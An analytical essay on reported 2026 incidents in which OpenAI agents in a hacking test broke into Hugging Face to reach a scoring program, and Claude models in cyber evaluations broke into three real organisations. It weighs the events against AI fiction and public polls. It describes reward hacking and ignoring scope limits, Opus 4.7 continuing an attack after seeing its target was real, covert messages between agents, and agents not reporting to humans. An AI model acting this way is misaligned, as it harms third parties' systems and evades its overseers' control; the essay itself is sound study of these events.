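The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning the models write out before they act. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting at the scoring program or information about it, and this was the main motive of about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. These figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

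OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted such investigations to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI.

### Three break-ins that the victims missed

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest break-in in April. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack the first incident of its kind, but Claude had already been inside real companies' systems without anyone knowing.

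Anthropic's instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, the internet was in fact available. The three models involved behaved differently when the evidence suggested that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the systems were real and carried on.
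- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- A research model that Anthropic has not released broke into one company, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

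Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. It also thinks the cause was more a badly set up test than a model with the wrong aims. That seems fair for two of the three models, but not for Opus 4.7, which carried out four of the six runs and had the information it needed to stop.

### Which parts of the plot were familiar

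| | Best-known films | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Freedom, survival or power | Passing a test | Completing an exercise, mostly in the belief that it was simulated |
| Number | One machine, or one network that commands many | About 700 separate agents | One agent per run, in six runs |
| Setting | A city at war, a spaceship, an inventor's house | A hacking test inside a company | Hacking tests with an outside partner |
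| Who noticed | Usually the people under attack | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Anthropic, up to three months later |

Someone who knew only the films, in which the machine often fights to stay alive, would probably not have guessed the motive. Some of OpenAI's agents agreed to ruin their own chances to benefit the others. One agent told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term that here meant almost certainly failing its own task. A Hugging Face employee who helped write up the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious (Fortune, 2026).

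Bostrom's paperclip machine is a closer match, because it too gains power only to finish a narrow job. But unlike the paperclip machine, which does what its makers told it to do, OpenAI's agents broke their instructions. They were allowed only one way into each practice program, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds before attacking it anyway. Developers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that nobody intended. OpenAI points to an example from a decade ago, a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished. That program would have been a better guide to the events of July 2026 than the Terminator.

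The number of agents was less novel, since the robots in *R.U.R.* also rebel as a group. The films don't show the disorganisation of OpenAI's agents, which divided up the work, got in one another's way and apologised for false alarms. One suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. The agent that had found Hugging Face login details for the group vetoed the email as manipulative, but it did not object to hacking the company.

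The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", which sounds like science fiction. Tice and colleagues' experiments suggest that models can learn how an AI behaves from text about AI, so stories may have partly shaped how the agents described themselves. OpenAI has a simpler explanation. It had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes the habit spread to agents meant to work alone.

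Fiction anticipated the mistake Claude made. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer doesn't distinguish between a simulated nuclear war and a real one, and nearly starts a real one. In *Ex Machina*, a machine named Ava escapes while a visitor is testing it. Both films got the setting roughly right, but Ava wants to get out of the house, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was trying to escape.

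The incident differs most from the films in how people discovered it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and one internal team saw some of these messages late that month. On 4 July, heavy traffic crashed the software library. Security staff closed a loophole and rebuilt the library, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know that the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed.

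Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Anthropic managed to reach two of its victims, and neither had noticed anything. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing, and none that told one. One agent wrote that it was not its task to report exposed passwords.

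This is weak, suggestive evidence for the crowding-out claim. A person who expects a rogue AI to begin with an attack might well mistake a crashed software library for an ordinary technical fault. But OpenAI's staff may never have thought about films. The company's explanation is that the team that saw the messages and the leaders who handled the crash had different information, which also happens in organisations that don't work with AI.

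### "Skynet Day"

Journalists immediately compared the incident to films. ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article, gives "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July. That was nine days after the attack ended and the day after OpenAI's announcement, when the news was spreading. The article compares the agents with HAL, the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door, and the alien queen in *Aliens* that learns to use a lift. The dinosaurs and the alien queen aren't machines, but the comparison fits because they do something nobody thought they could do, and their motives hardly matter.

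The same article says that Skynet itself is not at hand and explains how the film differs from what happened. This is premediation in the broad sense. The strict sense applies less well, because Grusin's media shock comes from watching a catastrophe live, and the public could not watch this one at all. The picture at the top of the article is a photograph of OpenAI's logo on a phone, which could also accompany a story about the company's finances. *The Terminator* had not prepared viewers for that image, and they needed no preparation for it.

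When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, "no one really cared", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. The alarm came only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, although the break-in was the same. One explanation is that the second version had a familiar plot, in which a machine escapes from its makers. In the first version, an AI agent of unknown origin had hacked a company, and readers could picture a criminal at the keyboard.

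But the second announcement also contained real news. A criminal who sends an AI agent to steal data is committing an old crime with a new tool. An agent that breaks in unasked is a different kind of problem, so even people who had never seen a film about AI would have had good reason to pay more attention to the second announcement. OpenAI is also far better known than Hugging Face. The five-day delay therefore fits the idea that stories direct attention, but is only weak evidence for it.

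Sceptics thought the attention was a mistake. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI was promoting the story because a dangerous-sounding product makes a company seem powerful and worth investing in. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames journalists and other observers for believing the industry's account and spreading panic. He argues that the agents followed a logical path that OpenAI had failed to close off, and that this was neither cheating nor hacking.

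Thickstun is right that OpenAI had something to gain, but he spoke before the independent investigators published anything. Their report makes the episode look worse than OpenAI's first account did, although OpenAI chose which period they could examine and could remove information from the report. Higgins's objection is weaker because the agents' own reasoning contradicts it. One agent wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. An open path explains how the agents got out, but it does not make the rest of what they did part of the task.

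### Public concern before and after July

Polls from autumn 2026 show little of the calm that the dampening claim might suggest. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

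Earlier polls are too different to show whether this is a rise. Surveys had put concern about losing control of AI at about 60 percent, but losing control is different from extinction, and a few words can change a poll result by more than 13 points. Quinnipiac's March poll is no better as a baseline, because it mainly recorded general concern and surprise at the pace of development. Someone could be surprised by the speed of AI in March and fear human extinction in September without having changed their mind.

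Even a clear rise would be little evidence for or against dampening, which is about the shock on the day. Concern two months later is closer to the low-level fear that Grusin expects between disasters, and there was a lot of it, but his theory is not needed to explain it. OpenAI, the company responsible, had itself called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, and people may have worried simply because they took that warning seriously.

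The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Sixty-four percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. A simpler explanation than the influence of fiction is that the under-30s have their whole careers ahead of them in a job market that AI may upset. Someone could also argue that longer exposure to stories about killer robots had hardened the over-60s, most of whom were adults when *The Terminator* came out.

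Two of these polls are evidence against crowding out. After a summer of headlines about AI acting by itself, the Quinnipiac respondents were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, respondents did not have to choose between the two concerns.

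Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was that driverless trucks would take his job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and added that he could do nothing to control AI because "it's going to evolve". His resignation is what the channelling claim predicts for someone thinking about the film. But he might have felt equally powerless without it, since one truck driver has little say in what OpenAI builds.

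CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. That resembles Grusin's account of Iraq, in which people argued about the details and took the war for granted. But the same poll found them optimistic about scientific advances from AI. People who expect AI to bring benefits have a good reason to want it developed carefully rather than stopped, even if they don't think it is inevitable.

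None of this can settle the dampening claim, because everyone polled belonged to a public that already knew the stories, and anyone who hadn't heard of Skynet could read about it in the coverage of the attack. A calmer reaction would have been just as hard to interpret, because most people lost nothing when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The autumn polls may be most useful as a baseline. If another incident follows, researchers could ask the same people the same questions to see whether they have become harder to alarm or, like the viewers who watched earlier disasters live, easier to alarm.

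### What the companies and the government did

The companies acted before most of these polls were taken. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began a review that it says was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the break-ins also led to a temporary halt in training.

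OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack. By 26 August it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed its stricter safeguards to both the attack and the ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. That ability might have called for some of the same precautions even if the agents had never left their test.

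Earlier warnings may have affected how quickly staff at the two companies saw what the event meant, though neither company needed films to notice that something had gone wrong. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". He already had a category for it. The OpenAI staff who repaired the crashed library on 5 July saw a security problem, and the company needed two more weeks and a second alarm to understand the rest. Graham had already read OpenAI's explanation, so the comparison is not fair. Still, it suggests that imagining an event in advance may do more to help people recognise it than to keep them calm.

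By October, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. The attack may have encouraged them, but the rapid improvement of their models may have too. People in the field had been asking for a pause since at least the open letter of 2023. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, while 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

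Trump's argument makes powerful AI seem unavoidable without drawing on fiction. If China will build it whatever the United States does, stopping seems pointless, and the only choice left is who builds it first. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who also spoke to the pollsters' reporters, had heard this reasoning and rejected it. She could not see why her country had to build the machines just because another country did.
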